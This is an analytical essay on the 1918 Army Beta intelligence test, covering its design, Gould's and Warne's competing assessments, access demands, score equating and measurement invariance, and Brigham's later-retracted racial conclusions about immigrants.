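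In the number-checking test, men compared two columns of numbers and put a cross beside each matching pair. The examiner first demonstrated on a blackboard, starting with 62 and 62. He pointed to the two 6's and then the two 2's, nodded, said "Yes," and made a cross in the air. At 59 and 56, he shook his head over the 9 and the 6. For the next three pairs, he had the whole room call out "Yes" when the numbers matched, so he could hear whether at least some of the men had understood. The pairs in the booklet ranged from three digits to eleven. In the final pair, 6543920817 and 6543920871, only the last two digits were swapped.

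In picture completion, the men drew the missing part of each picture. The examiner pointed to a hand with a missing finger and said, "Fix it." The demonstrator looked puzzled, so the examiner pointed to where the finger should have been and repeated the words, which showed the men what "fix it" meant. The demonstrator then drew the finger. The next drawing was a fish without an eye. Official ASVAB's *Army Alpha* lists a mouth, a nose and a chimney among the answers to sample drawings.

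In the final part, geometrical construction, the men saw a square beside two or three smaller shapes and drew lines in the square to show how the shapes would fill it. The examiner demonstrated by laying cardboard pieces over the drawn shapes to show that they were the same size, then fitting the pieces together on top of the square. The men had no cardboard and had to fit the shapes together in their heads.

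The Beta has no counterpart to the Alpha's synonyms or word analogies, which would have been difficult to draw. Leaving them out narrowed the range of reasoning the test could sample.

### From fifteen tests to seven

The psychologists tried out fifteen candidate tests early in 1918 and ended up with seven. Warne and colleagues report that the psychologists piloted the instructions along with the tests several times to make sure the men understood what to do.

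The official history shows that the Beta's designers knew they could infer little about the cause of a zero from the score alone. Dropping the tests with the most zeros was a sensible precaution, but it would remove a well-explained test that was too difficult along with an easier one that nobody could follow. They still kept geometrical construction despite its many zeros. Brigham thought that this test began with items that were too hard, ended with items that were too easy, and needed more items at both ends.

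The easy maze at the beginning got everybody started and gave each man practice in the routine for the rest of the hour, which was to watch the platform and then do the same in the booklet. Because the maze was easy, examiners learned little from it about the abler men, who could have done more mazes in the time.

During the trials, the Beta's time limits ran from two to five minutes, and every part that survived had between 15 seconds and two minutes more than in the final version. The psychologists shortened the limits after finding that literate men who took both tests scored higher on the Beta than on the Alpha. The longer limits made the Beta too easy, so it distinguished poorly between low scorers, and its results did not match the Alpha's. Shortening the limits was the simplest way to make the test harder.

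Literate men were the obvious people to use for this comparison. Reading should not hold down the Alpha score of a man who reads English well, so a higher score on the Beta suggests that the Beta is easier. This inference is weaker if some of the "literate" men were slow readers. Part of their advantage on the Beta would then have come from not having to read, as the test intended, and the shorter time limits would have removed some of that advantage. Warne and colleagues do not say how well these men read.

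Gould attacked the final time limits as a frantic rush. He gave the Beta to 53 of his Harvard students, and most of them could not finish the X-O series, the digit-symbol test or the number checking. But 58% of them earned an A, so at least a few must have done so without finishing every part. Warne and colleagues argue that shortening the time limits may have accidentally improved the test, because later research found mental speed to be an important component of intelligence.

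That defense works better for Harvard students than for the men the army had in mind. A man who seldom writes may draw ninety symbols slowly even if he thinks quickly, and a tight time limit would then lower his score. The psychologists could have made the Beta harder by adding more difficult items, as Brigham later suggested for the X-O series and the geometrical construction. This would have required more work and a longer booklet, but it would not have made the score depend more on how fast a man could use a pencil.

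## What the Beta still required of the men who took it

In a letter written more than forty years after the war, one examiner recalled that some of the men who took the Beta had never held a pencil before. Warne and colleagues quote the letter as a sign of how hard the men tried. It also suggests that the Beta replaced some access demands with others. Men no longer needed to read English, but they had to draw a line through a maze, copy symbols and write figures within a time limit.

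| Part | What a man needed besides the ability to solve it |
|---|---|
| Maze | Control of a pencil |
| Cube analysis | Seeing a flat drawing as a pile of solid blocks; writing numerals |
| X-O series | Working along a row from left to right |
| Digit-symbol | Recognizing numerals; copying strange shapes quickly |
| Number checking | Telling numerals apart quickly |
| Picture completion | Knowing the objects in the pictures; drawing |
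| Geometrical construction | Drawing lines accurately inside a small square |

Every part also required a man to follow the mime from wherever he was sitting, and to work fast.

The model from the previous sections needs one more term for this. Let *w* be the chance that a man gets an answer he has worked out onto the paper before time runs out. His chance of a right answer is then

*p* = *i* × *t* × *c* × *w*.

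A hypothetical recruit reasons well (*c* = 0.9), usually follows the mime (*i* = 0.9), recognizes most of what is on the page (*t* = 0.8) and is clumsy with a pencil (*w* = 0.6). Multiplying these values gives him a 0.39 chance of success. If the test were in printed English and *t* fell to 0.2, his chance would be about 0.10, so the Beta roughly quadruples his score. But a clerk who reasons no better and meets every other demand would score 0.9. The recruit's difficulties with the mime, the page and the pencil are each modest, but together they cut his score by more than half.

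Nobody measured these quantities in 1918. Gould believed they were very low for most of the men, and Warne and colleagues believe they were mostly high.

### The pictures and the numerals

Gould accused the picture completion test of "blatant cultural biases." He cited items involving crab legs, bowling balls, tennis nets and the diamond missing from a playing card, and reported that the missing horn of a phonograph had stumped his own students. Warne and colleagues object that he never explained why these items would be hard for an illiterate man or an immigrant. Some items may have been easy for illiterate men, since rural Americans were twice as likely as city people to be illiterate, and a farm worker would probably notice at once that a pig had no tail.

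Half a century before Gould, Klineberg showed the pictures to a group of children on the Yakima Indian Reservation in Washington State. *An Experimental Study of Speed and Other Factors in "Racial" Differences* (Klineberg, 1928) reports that a very large proportion failed to see that the tennis court had no net, the bowler no ball and the light bulb no filament. Some also had trouble with the envelope that lacked a stamp and with the playing card. Klineberg explains, as Gould did not, that these things were not part of the children's lives. He gives no counts, and these were children rather than draftees, so the size of the effect on army scores is unknown.

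He also repeats a case from the anthropologist Franz Boas. An Italian child was shown a drawing of a house without a chimney and drew a crucifix over it. The child had understood the task and added something missing that every house had in his experience. An examiner looking for a chimney would have marked him wrong.

Warne and colleagues recommend the Beta to modern researchers and claim that many of its parts require little specific cultural knowledge, though they concede that picture completion is an exception. They do not discuss Klineberg's study.

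Yet this part had the fewest zero scores, about 0.6% by their reading of the army's charts. The pictures could still have been biased, because zero scores identify only the men who could not get started. A man who did not recognize five of the twenty objects would lose a quarter of the marks and still score well above zero.

Gould also complained that three parts of the test used written numbers. Warne and colleagues reply that most Beta takers were born in the United States, that many had been to school for a while, and that almost 70% of foreign-born draftees had lived in the country for more than five years. They estimate that only 10 to 12% of examinees were immigrants who had lived there for less than five years.

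That estimate may be too low. It matches the result of assuming that recent arrivals made up 30% of the immigrants who took the Beta, the same share as among all foreign-born draftees. But a third of foreign-born draftees took the Alpha, and they had presumably been in the country longest. If all the recent arrivals took the Beta, they would have been 16 to 18% of the men who took it. Even 10% would be about 48,000 men. Most of them would have known the numerals, which much of Europe shared, so Warne and colleagues are probably right that numerals baffled few. But recognizing a 7 is easier than writing one quickly or comparing two ten-digit numbers under a time limit.

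### Seeing the blackboard

Camps gave the tests in whatever buildings they had, including storehouses, hospital buildings and mess halls, and some men worked sitting on the floor. Gould wrote that the rooms often had poor acoustics, lighting and lines of sight. He quoted a complaint, which he attributed to the chief tester at Camp Hancock in Georgia, that the room was too full and that men at the back could not hear well enough to understand the instructions.

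Warne and colleagues traced the quotation to one of fourteen commanding officers whose opinions the camp's commander had collected. None of the fourteen had conducted the tests, and the other thirteen reports were favorable. Warne and colleagues also found nothing in the official history to support Gould's "often." These findings weaken Gould's evidence considerably.

Their own inference from the officers' approval is weaker. They argue that if conditions had been bad enough to invalidate the scores, very few people in the army seem to have noticed. But an officer who received a list of grades could not tell that one man had earned a D because he sat behind a pillar, and he could find the grades useful overall even if some were wrong for this reason. A clear view also mattered more on the Beta than on the Alpha, because a man who missed a gesture had few words to rely on.

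As evidence that the men were confused, Gould argued that vast numbers scored zero on parts of the test because they "could not fathom the instructions." Warne and colleagues found that the share of zeros ranged from about 0.6% to 9.7% depending on the part, with an average of 5.1%. On the Beta as a whole, 4.0% of examinees scored below 10 out of 118 and 2.6% scored below 5, so most men understood at least some parts. If the same rates held for all 483,469 men who took the Beta, about 19,000 scored below 10.

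The figures for separate parts come from men literate enough to take the Alpha as well, and the army published no such breakdown for a more representative sample. So the 9.7% does not measure how often the Beta's intended test-takers failed to understand a part.

Warne and colleagues also point out that the parts Gould considered badly explained were the hardest in the army's trials. But a part that nobody could follow would also have looked hard. The army's repeated trials of the instructions are better evidence in the Beta's defense.

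### Gould's students and the replication

Gould based his complaint about the time limits on 53 Harvard students he tested. Warne and colleagues repeated the exercise with introductory psychology students at their university in Utah, which admits nearly all applicants. They showed the instructions on video, following the army's script, and 205 students took every part. The table compares how many students in each group finished each part.

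| Part | Gould's 53 students | Replication, 205 students |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 93% |
| Cube analysis | 40% | 21% |
| X-O series | 85% | 64% |
| Digit-symbol | 23% | 48% |
| Number checking | 34% | 25% |
| Picture completion | 92% | 73% |
| Geometrical construction | 75% | 77% |

Warne and colleagues write that most of Gould's students left three parts unfinished, including the X-O series. But their own figures show that 45 of the 53 students finished the X-O series, and that the third part most left unfinished was cube analysis.

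Fewer than half the students in the replication finished the same three parts: cube analysis, digit-symbol and number checking. Warne and colleagues therefore confirmed Gould's observation, but they conclude that his criticism of the time limits was baseless, since an examiner can rank people by how far they get on a test that few of them finish.

Gould used baby blocks to show his students that the drawings in the cube test represented solid objects. Warne and colleagues left the model out because they couldn't find cubes without symbols on them, and the share of their students who finished the test was about half that of Gould's. The blocks may have helped Gould's students, or those students may simply have been faster, since they also finished the X-O series and the pictures more often, with no model.

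Warne and colleagues had predicted that their students would score at least as well as Gould's. They suspected that his hostility to the test had influenced how he gave it, and they expected the general rise in test scores since his day to raise their students' scores. But 14% of their students earned an A, compared with 58% of his. They attributed the gap mainly to differences in ability between the two student bodies and concluded that Gould had probably given the test honestly.

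The replication also found that the test had low reliability, meaning how consistently a test ranks people. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the parts of a test agree and is 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.489 for the whole test. The students' scores had a standard deviation of 9.96 points, so the typical error in one student's score was 9.96 × √(1 − 0.489), or about 7 points.

The Beta may have been more reliable in the army than among these students, because draftees differed from one another more than college students do, and the same error distorts a ranking less when the true differences are larger. Warne and colleagues equate a gap of 1.9 points in the army's data with 0.088 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 21.6 points. If the typical error was also 7.1 points in 1918, the reliability would have been 1 − 7.1²/21.6², or about 0.89. This estimate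 is rough because nobody knows whether the error was the same size for men who had hardly ever used a pencil.

The students' total Beta scores correlated at 0.379 with their self-reported scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, and at 0.143 with their self-reported college grades. The first correlation moderately supports the claim that the Beta measures some general ability, but the second provides almost no support. Neither bears on access, because these students read English and had used pencils and numerals since childhood. The replication therefore provides evidence about *c* in people whose other three terms were close to 1. Warne and colleagues suggest giving the test to people whose schooling and English are closer to those of the original examinees.

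### What the army's correlations can show

Data from 1918 come closer to those examinees. Beta scores correlated at 0.811 with Alpha scores and at 0.727 with the Stanford-Binet, which means the Beta shared about 66% of its variation with the Alpha and 53% with the Stanford-Binet. Gould did not report these correlations, which are good evidence that the Beta measured much the same thing as the established tests for men who could read.

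The correlation between Alpha and Beta scores is not evidence that the Beta worked for men who could not read, because it included only men literate enough to take both tests. Those men should score similarly on both, but an illiterate man who reasoned well should get a different result on the Beta, since the army created it for that purpose. If the two tests had matched perfectly in a group that included many such men, the Beta would have failed to correct the Alpha's results for them. The Stanford-Binet cannot provide the missing evidence either, because the examiner gave it in English.

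Warne and colleagues also tested Gould's worry about numerals with factor analysis, which explains the correlations between the parts of a test by a small number of underlying abilities, or factors. If some men reasoned well but struggled with numerals, scores on cube analysis, digit-symbol and number checking should have correlated with each other more strongly than one general ability would predict. The researchers compared a one-factor model with a two-factor model that separated those three parts from the other four. In two army samples, of 693 and 1,102 men, the two factors correlated at 0.975, so they were almost the same, and the second factor hardly improved the fit.

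This is reasonable evidence that numerals did not create a separate obstacle for the men in those samples. But the method can detect an access demand only if it affects some parts of the test and not others. All seven parts required the men to use a pencil, follow mimed instructions and work against the clock. A man who struggled with any of these would have done worse on all seven parts, and the analysis could not have distinguished his difficulty from the single general factor.

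Their analysis of the 205 students appears to contain a mistake. In a one-factor model, each part's loading is its correlation with the common factor, and the product of two parts' loadings is the correlation that the model predicts between them. The published loadings for the maze and the X-O series are 0.842 and 0.940, which predict a correlation of 0.79, but the students' actual correlation was 0.134. The published numbers look like the share of variation that the factor leaves unexplained. For the X-O series, the loading in the two-factor model is 0.244, and 1 − 0.244² is 0.940. The true loadings would then be about 0.40 and 0.24, which predict a correlation of 0.10. Warne and colleagues argue that separating the numeral parts was artificial for these students because the loadings dropped in the two-factor model. If the published numbers are unexplained shares, there was no such drop.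 This possible mistake does not affect the army results.

Within groups of similar background, the median correlation between years of education and test score was 0.65 for the Alpha and 0.55 for the Beta, so the variation that scores shared with schooling fell from about 42% to 30%. Removing English seems to have made the test less dependent on schooling, though part of the fall may have occurred because Beta takers differed less in years of schooling.

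The remaining 0.55 has at least three possible explanations, and the correlation alone cannot show how much each contributed. Able boys may have stayed in school longer, the explanation the official history favored. School may have improved their reasoning. Or school may have taught them to hold a pencil, write numerals and work quickly when told to, in which case some of the correlation came from access demands.

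Warne and colleagues give more weight to a comparison of foreign-born and native-born white draftees with equal schooling. Among men with fourth-grade schooling, the lowest level in the army's tables, the foreign-born scored slightly higher on the Beta. Among those with eighth-grade schooling, the foreign-born scored 1.9 points lower, too little to change the typical man's grade on the test. Warne and colleagues conclude that language was probably not a problem even for the least educated.

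The fourth-grade figures weaken this conclusion, because the foreign-born men also scored slightly higher on the *Alpha*, which was mostly English text. The camps had probably already sent immigrants with poor English to the Beta, so those who took the Alpha could cope with its English. Since the comparison doesn't detect a language barrier on the Alpha, it can't rule one out on the Beta. The comparison also leaves out men who had left school before fourth grade or had never gone, who were the least familiar with a pencil and a page of numerals.

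### Working slowly and making fewer mistakes

Klineberg studied speed, another of the Beta's demands, using tests that involved no paper. In the summer of 1926, he gave wooden form boards and similar puzzles to 120 Yakima children and to 107 white children in Toppenish, a town on the reservation. He told them all to work as quickly as possible, and recorded their time and mistakes. The table gives the medians for four puzzles.

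| Puzzle | Yakima children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Mare and foal | 33 s, 1 error | 29 s, 2 errors |
| Casuist form board | 79 s, 3 errors | 71 s, 5 errors |
| Triangle | 67.5 s, 10 errors | 48 s, 11.5 errors |
| Healy "A" | 95 s, 17 moves | 85 s, 25 moves |

On every puzzle, the white children were faster and the Yakima children more accurate. Two ten-year-olds were extreme cases. A white boy tried pieces all over the Casuist board and finished in 66 seconds with 14 errors, while a Yakima boy took 137 seconds and made none. Which boy ranked higher would depend on whether the examiner scored only time or only errors.

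Klineberg separated pace from success by dividing each child's time by the number of moves. Among children of twelve and over, the Yakima median on the Healy puzzle was 4.3 seconds per move, compared with 2.8 for the white children. He then tested Native American students at Haskell Institute in Kansas, a boarding school with a full timetable and white teachers who valued promptness. The Haskell students' median was 2.3. On the mare and foal board, they took 3.1 seconds per move, between the white children's 2.9 and the Yakima children's 3.6.

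Klineberg concluded that pace depended mostly on upbringing. The evidence is suggestive, but faster children may have been more likely to go to Haskell, and students who had been there longer were not consistently faster than newcomers. He admitted that he preferred environmental explanations on principle when the facts fitted either kind. Telford (1932), in *Test performance of full and mixed-blood North Dakota Indians*, used two of the same puzzles with twelve-year-olds and also found that Native American and white children differed more in speed than in accuracy.

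This matters for the Beta because defenders of the army tests could answer complaints about speed by citing the Alpha experiment in which men given double time kept almost the same order. Klineberg thought this did not answer the complaint. Extra time changes the ranking little when everyone hurries, but a timed test may still be unfair when some people hurry and others do not.

His own data illustrate the difference. Within each group, children who took longer on the Healy puzzle also tended to make more moves. The correlation was 0.95 among white children in New York and 0.91 among the Yakima children. Yet the slower group made fewer moves than the faster one, the opposite of what those correlations alone would suggest.

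On the Beta's digit-symbol test, a man who took two seconds per symbol could complete 60 in the two minutes allowed, while an equally accurate man who took three seconds could complete 40. If everyone from one community worked at the slower pace, each would lose a third of his score, but the ranking of the men within that community and any correlation calculated within it would not change.

### The search for a culture-free test

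After the war, psychologists used wordless tests to compare immigrant and native-born children. Klineberg reviewed their findings and reported that immigrant children often did better without the words. Pintner tested schoolchildren in New York City and found that the foreign group scored below the American group on a verbal test but equaled it on his own non-language test. K. Murdoch gave the Beta itself to twelve-year-olds in Honolulu, where Asian children did much better on it than on a verbal test.

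In other studies, some groups still scored lower on tests without words, and researchers often concluded that language mattered little and the remaining gap was a real difference in intelligence. Florence Goodenough had children draw a human figure, which required no English, and ranked ethnic groups in much the same order as the verbal tests had. But removing language isolates intelligence only if language was the test's only access demand. A drawing test, for example, also favors children who have pencils at home and often draw people.

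Klineberg chose his puzzles because they required no English and depended less on schooling and culture. But he called their freedom from education and culture "only relative," because children differed in manual skill and in how much they had played with puzzles and blocks. He also described an experiment by Velma Helmer, a student at the University of Kansas, who wrote test questions about the foods, ceremonies and customs of tribes represented at Haskell. White children did clearly worse than Native American children on many of the questions.

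Even after these warnings, the psychologist Raymond Cattell published an intelligence test in 1940 that used abstract shapes and that he called culture-free. Later versions had the more modest name "culture fair." Goodenough also changed her mind. In a 1950 review written with Dale Harris, she called the search for a culture-free test illusory and rejected the assumption that a test without words must suit all groups equally.

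Scores on matrix tests rose steeply from one generation to the next, even though the format seems as likely as any to be independent of time and place. The taker sees a grid of abstract patterns with one missing and picks the piece that completes it, so there is nothing to read and no object to recognize. In the 1980s James Flynn, the political scientist for whom the Flynn effect is named, reported that Dutch conscripts had gained about 20 IQ points on such a test between 1952 and 1982. That is more than 0.4 standard deviations per decade. According to Warne and colleagues, scores on intelligence tests in the United States generally rose by 0.2 to 0.33 standard deviations per decade during the twentieth century. An average Dutch conscript of 1952 would have scored near the bottom tenth in 1982.

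Genes cannot have changed that much in thirty years. Perhaps the later conscripts were better at abstract reasoning because of longer schooling or better health. Or they may have been more used to treating shapes on a page as a puzzle with a rule behind it, which for some purposes is an access demand. Researchers still disagree about how much each explanation contributes. Either way, removing words from the test had not removed the influence of the environment in which the test takers grew up.

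Anyone can check whether a test is nonverbal by looking for words on the page, but checking whether it is free of access demands requires knowing what a particular taker can do. The Beta's mazes demanded almost nothing of a literate clerk beyond solving them, but quite a lot more of a man holding a pencil for the first time. Every format makes some access demands, because the taker has to perceive the task and give an answer. A spoken question requires hearing and a shared language, and a form board requires sight or touch and a steady hand. Replacing a paragraph with a diagram in a test for an AI model likewise removes some reading but adds the work of interpreting an image. Testers can choose demands that the takers are likely to meet, but they still have to find out whether the takers meet them.

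## Comparing scores from two different tests

In 1918, a score of 100 earned a man an A on the Beta, but he needed 135 for an A on the Alpha. The tests had different questions and different maximum scores, 118 for the Beta and 212 for the Alpha, so the raw scores were of little use for comparison. The army still had to compare men who had taken different tests. A personnel officer balancing two companies usually had only an Alpha or a Beta score for each recruit.

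### How two tests can agree in one group and mislead in another

*Equating* means converting scores from different tests to one scale so that people can compare them. A common method is to give both tests to the same group and match the scores by rank. If 60 points on one test and 34 on the other both put a man exactly in the middle of the group, the conversion table treats the two scores as equal.

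In an invented example, five men read English easily and five newcomers read it badly. Each group has one man at each of five levels of reasoning. All ten take a verbal test marked out of 100 and a picture test marked out of 50. The newcomers lose half their marks on the verbal test because of their poor English, and 8 points on the picture test because they are inexperienced with a pencil.

| Level of reasoning | Readers: verbal | Readers: picture | Newcomers: verbal | Newcomers: picture |
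|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 26 | 20 | 18 |
| 3 | 60 | 34 | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | 80 | 42 | 40 | 34 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 42 |

An examiner who equates the tests using the readers gets a simple formula:

verbal score = 2.5 × (picture score − 10).

The conversion is exactly right for all five readers. But the newcomer at level 3 scores 26 on the picture test, which converts to 40, the verbal score of a reader at level 2. That is a full level too low, though his actual verbal score of 30 would have placed him lower still. If the examiner gives readers the verbal test and newcomers the picture test, the converted scores will put the newcomers one level behind on average, although the two groups reason equally well. The examiner could not detect this error from the readers' scores, or from the correlation between the newcomers' scores on the two tests, since both tests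 put those five men in the same order.

The picture test in this example lacks *measurement invariance*, the property that the same score reflects the same level of capability in every group that takes the test. In symbols, if *x* is a score, *θ* the level of capability and *g* the group, invariance requires

*P*(*x* | *θ*, *g*) = *P*(*x* | *θ*).

A test is invariant across groups if, once the examiner knows a man's capability, knowing his group does not change the prediction of his score. Here the group does change the prediction, because a reader at level 2 and a newcomer at level 3 both score 26 points. Establishing invariance requires data from more than one group.

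### Letter grades

The army first tried to make the scores comparable by using the same letter grades for both tests, with different cut-offs. An A required 135 points on the Alpha (64% of the maximum) and 100 on the Beta (85%). The proportionally higher cut-off on the Beta is consistent with the army's finding that literate men did better on it than on the Alpha. However, that finding does not show where the cut-off should have been for men who had hardly ever used a pencil.

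Brigham reproduces an army chart that gives some evidence of what a high grade on the Alpha meant. It covers 1,375 candidates in officers' training camps, and about nine out of ten of those with an A or a B on the Alpha eventually received commissions. He gives no such result for men with the same grades on the Beta. A commander reading a list of grades had no way to tell whether an A on one test predicted the same thing as an A on the other.

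### A scale built on 1,047 men

After the war the army's psychologists wanted to compare whole groups of men more precisely than letter grades allowed. They built a "combined scale" from 0 to 25, using the scores of the 1,047 men from English-speaking countries who had taken both tests. They treated the eight parts of the Alpha, the seven parts of the Beta and the Stanford-Binet as sixteen measures and worked out how these were related. Only 653 of the men had taken the Stanford-Binet.

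The resulting tables converted the scores of groups, not individuals. The Alpha tables spread all the men in a narrow band of scores, such as 50 to 54, over the combined scale in the proportions found among the 1,047. Other tables did the same for the Beta and the Stanford-Binet. An analyst could then estimate how a group whose members had taken different examinations would have scored if everyone had taken all three. If a man had taken more than one examination, only his last score counted.

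Brigham wrote that "the tests can very obviously be equated," and thought it was enough that thirteen of the sixteen measures gave roughly bell-shaped distributions. But the shape of a distribution has little to do with whether two tests measure the same thing. Men's height and grip strength both follow roughly bell-shaped curves, but matching them rank for rank would not make height a measure of strength.

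Brigham recognized a similar mistake when other people made it. The average white draftee scored 13.54 on the combined scale, which converts to a "mental age" of 13.14 on the Stanford-Binet, and writers announced that the average American had the mind of a thirteen-year-old. He called this ridiculous. It meant judging 93,955 soldiers by a standard based on about 82 fourteen-year-olds tested in California.

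The 1,047 men were also a narrow sample. All were white and born in English-speaking countries, yet Brigham used tables based on them to score 12,492 foreign-born draftees and 23,596 Black draftees. About 61% of the Black draftees were graded on the Beta, compared with 25% of the white draftees, so any error in the Beta table would affect the two groups' averages by different amounts.

Brigham assumed that errors would even out because he expected the same percentage of them among recruits born in Russia as among those born in Sweden. That expectation is reasonable for clerical errors, but not for a faulty conversion between two tests that the groups took in different proportions.

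### The same men with two different averages

The army could check the tables on other men, because 4,893 of the white draftees in its main sample had taken both tests. Their Alpha scores converted to an average of 10.78 on the combined scale, and their Beta scores to an average of 12.16. For the 1,047 men used to build the scale, the army compared four ways of dividing the cases between the two tables, and the averages were all between 13.83 and 13.97.

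Part of the 1.38-point gap would have arisen without any language problem. Examiners had sent most of the 4,893 to the Beta because they did badly on the Alpha, and people chosen for a low score on one test tend to score closer to the average on another. Based on Alpha scores, the 4,893 were about 3.05 points below the average of the 1,047. Since the correlation between the two tests was about 0.81, we would expect them to be about 0.81 × 3.05, or 2.5 points, below it based on Beta scores. That accounts for roughly 0.6 points of the gap and leaves about 0.8 to explain.

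The army's writers attributed the difference to language. They wrote that many of these men had failed the Alpha because of their English and could show more of their ability on the Beta, and that the difference "in no wise discredits the method." It supports giving such men the Beta, but it also shows that the conversion tables, which agreed closely for the men used to build them, could disagree by more than a point for others.

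Brigham replied that the gap had harmed almost nobody, because men who took both tests were scored on the Beta alone. It could have harmed only men who took just the Alpha when they should have taken the Beta as well. He calculated that even if these men made up a quarter of the Alpha takers among the newest immigrants, correcting their scores would raise that group's average by only 0.064 points.

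This calculation depends on the Beta table being right. About 68% of the newest immigrants got their scores through that table, which was based on 1,047 men whose results could not show how an Italian or a Russian of a given ability would do on the Beta. Brigham also pointed out that the immigrants' Alpha scores were distributed much like those of the 1,047. This similarity does not support using the table for immigrants, since poor English may have held abler men down to those scores.

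### What Brigham concluded from the scores

Immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher. The table shows each group's average on Brigham's combined scale, along with the share who took Alpha and the share who took Beta. The rest took individual examinations.

| Years in the US | Took Alpha | Took Beta | Average through Alpha | Average through Beta | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
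| 0–5 | 19% | 68% | 13.46 | 11.11 | 11.41 |
| 6–10 | 26% | 65% | 13.57 | 11.29 | 11.74 |
| 11–15 | 41% | 54% | 13.91 | 11.62 | 12.47 |
| 16–20 | 66% | 32% | 14.31 | 12.22 | 13.55 |
| Over 20 | 73% | 26% | 14.56 | 11.93 | 13.82 |

Immigrants who had lived in the United States for more than twenty years scored as well as native-born men, who averaged 13.77. The army's psychologists would not say whether the rise in scores with length of residence reflected intelligence or growing familiarity with American ways and tests.

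Brigham argued that if English and schooling had caused the rise in scores, it should appear in the Alpha but not the Beta, because the Beta needed no English. Since both scores rose by about 1.1 points, he concluded that the groups had "real differences in native intelligence" and that the United States was receiving duller immigrants every few years.

The argument works only if Beta scores did not depend on anything a man could learn by living in America. A man who had spent fifteen years there had probably had more practice than a recent arrival with pencils, printed forms and working against the clock, all of which helped on the Beta. The men with more than twenty years' residence had arrived as children. Brigham himself noted that the age limit of the draft was 31, so they had come at about eleven or younger and could have gone to American schools.

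Much of the overall rise also depended on the conversion between the tests. If the newest immigrants had kept their average on each test but taken the two tests in the same proportions as the longest-resident group, their overall average would have risen from 11.41 to about 12.81. More than half of the total rise of 2.41 points therefore came from a larger share of men taking the Alpha instead of the Beta. Brigham could answer that the abler men took the Alpha, but the men who had been in the country longest had also had the most time to learn English. If the Beta table rated immigrants one point too low, the error would lower the newest group's average by 0.68 points and the longest-resident group's by only 0.26, creating a spurious gap of 0.42 points.

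Brigham also responded to the objection that the tests favored people used to American life. He wrote that adjusting to the conditions of a test was part of intelligence, and that a man who could not cope with a typically American situation had an undesirable trait. One can define intelligence that way, but a few pages later he assumed that the tests measured inborn intelligence, which contradicts this definition because familiarity with American customs is learned.

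He then ranked countries by the share of their immigrants who scored above the average native-born white draftee. England came first with 67.3%, followed by Scotland and Holland. Russia had 18.9%, Italy 14.4% and Poland, in last place, 12.2%. To get scores by race, he estimated what fraction of each population's "blood" was Nordic, Alpine or Mediterranean and divided up the scores accordingly. The averages were 13.28 for Nordic, 11.67 for Alpine and 11.43 for Mediterranean. He admitted that he had made the estimates as a novice in anthropology.

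To rule out language, Brigham removed the Nordics from English-speaking countries. The remaining Nordics averaged 12.97, still 1.30 points above the Alpine group, and he took this as proof that race was the cause. But the groups also differed in how long they had lived in the United States. Germany's share of immigrants fell from 18.7% between 1887 and 1897 to 2.5% between 1913 and 1917, while Italy's rose from 12.4% to 20.0%. German recruits had probably had longer, on average, to learn English and get used to American schools and workplaces. The army had not broken down each country's scores by length of residence, so Brigham could not separate the two explanations. Nautilus' *The Creator of the SAT Was an Infamous Eugenicist* also points out that his racial ranking followed the order in which the groups had arrived.

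His dates also fitted badly. By his own account, the main change in immigrants' origins came in the 1890s, but the large drop in scores was among those who arrived after 1902. He explained this by supposing that each race had also begun to send inferior members.

Brigham recommended highly selective immigration laws and, more important in his view, measures to stop "defective strains" in the existing population from reproducing.

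Black scholars objected to such comparisons at the time. Facing History & Ourselves reprints a passage in which W. E. B. Du Bois attacked a comparison of 4,730 Black recruits from Louisiana and Mississippi with 28,052 white recruits from Illinois. He wrote that an earlier measure of schoolchildren had only recorded the ignorance and poverty of their surroundings. Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions* includes a similar complaint that Horace Mann Bond made in June 1924. He thought it unfair to compare children from the crowded East Side of New York with those of a professional family on Morningside Heights.

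### The dispute over the immigration law

Congress passed a severe new immigration law in 1924, the year after Brigham's book came out. *Inventing The SAT* (Owen, 1984) recounts that Leon Kamin and Gould held that the book was instrumental in the law's passage. They even connected it with the deaths of European Jews who could not get American visas in the 1930s.

Mark Snyderman and R. J. Herrnstein disagreed. They went through the congressional debates and hearings and concluded in 1983 that the test results were "surely not crucial" and most likely "immaterial." Owen finds them persuasive on this point, though he is scathing about Brigham. Warne and colleagues cite their work as a criticism of Gould's history.

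Brigham's book gives some support to the skeptics. It discusses a law already in force that limited immigration from each country to 3% of the people from that country living in the United States in 1910, so Congress had begun to restrict immigration by nationality before the book appeared. Yerkes certainly hoped that legislators would use the book, since his foreword says that Brigham had done them a notable service. The debates and hearings would not record every private conversation or newspaper article that influenced a vote, so the book could still have had an indirect effect. But they are the obvious place to look for a decisive effect, and Snyderman and Herrnstein did not find one.

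### Why Brigham withdrew his conclusions

By 1930 Brigham had adapted the Alpha into the SAT, the American college admissions test. That year he retracted his findings in an article, *Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups*, which drew on a study that had found faults in how the army compared and combined its tests.

One objection was that the tests added up scores from unlike subtests. A man with 15 points in arithmetic and 5 in vocabulary has the same total as a man with 5 and 15, but if the two subtests measure different abilities, the total describes neither man well. The Alpha added eight subtests this way. On the combined scale, an Alpha total then counted as equivalent to a Beta total from seven other subtests, which compounded the problem.

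This objection may be too strong for the Beta. When Warne and colleagues analyzed the army samples, a single factor fitted the scores on the test's parts well. But those samples cannot show that the total score meant the same thing for immigrants.

Brigham's other objection was that tests in a particular language can fairly compare only people who have had equal opportunities to learn it. In 1923 he had rejected a broader principle, proposed by the psychologist T. R. Garth, that racial groups should be compared only when their educational opportunities were as nearly equal as possible. Brigham had called that requirement "misleading and unsound." Now he accepted the principle for language, and wrote that his earlier study "with its entire hypothetical superstructure of racial differences collapses completely."

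Owen thinks the retraction has received too much credit. Brigham gave his own book only two sentences, did not mention Black Americans, and blamed "existing tests" without giving up the idea that races differ in intelligence. These points are fair, but Brigham's final sentence rejected using those tests to compare "national and racial groups", which would cover his ranking of Black draftees.

None of this means that the army was wrong to offer a second test. But comparing an illiterate man's Beta score with another man's Alpha score required more evidence. The army could have looked for it by tracking how men who had taken each test did in jobs that needed little English. If men with the same letter grade had done equally well, whichever test they had taken and whether they were immigrants or native-born, that would have given some support for using the same grades for both tests.

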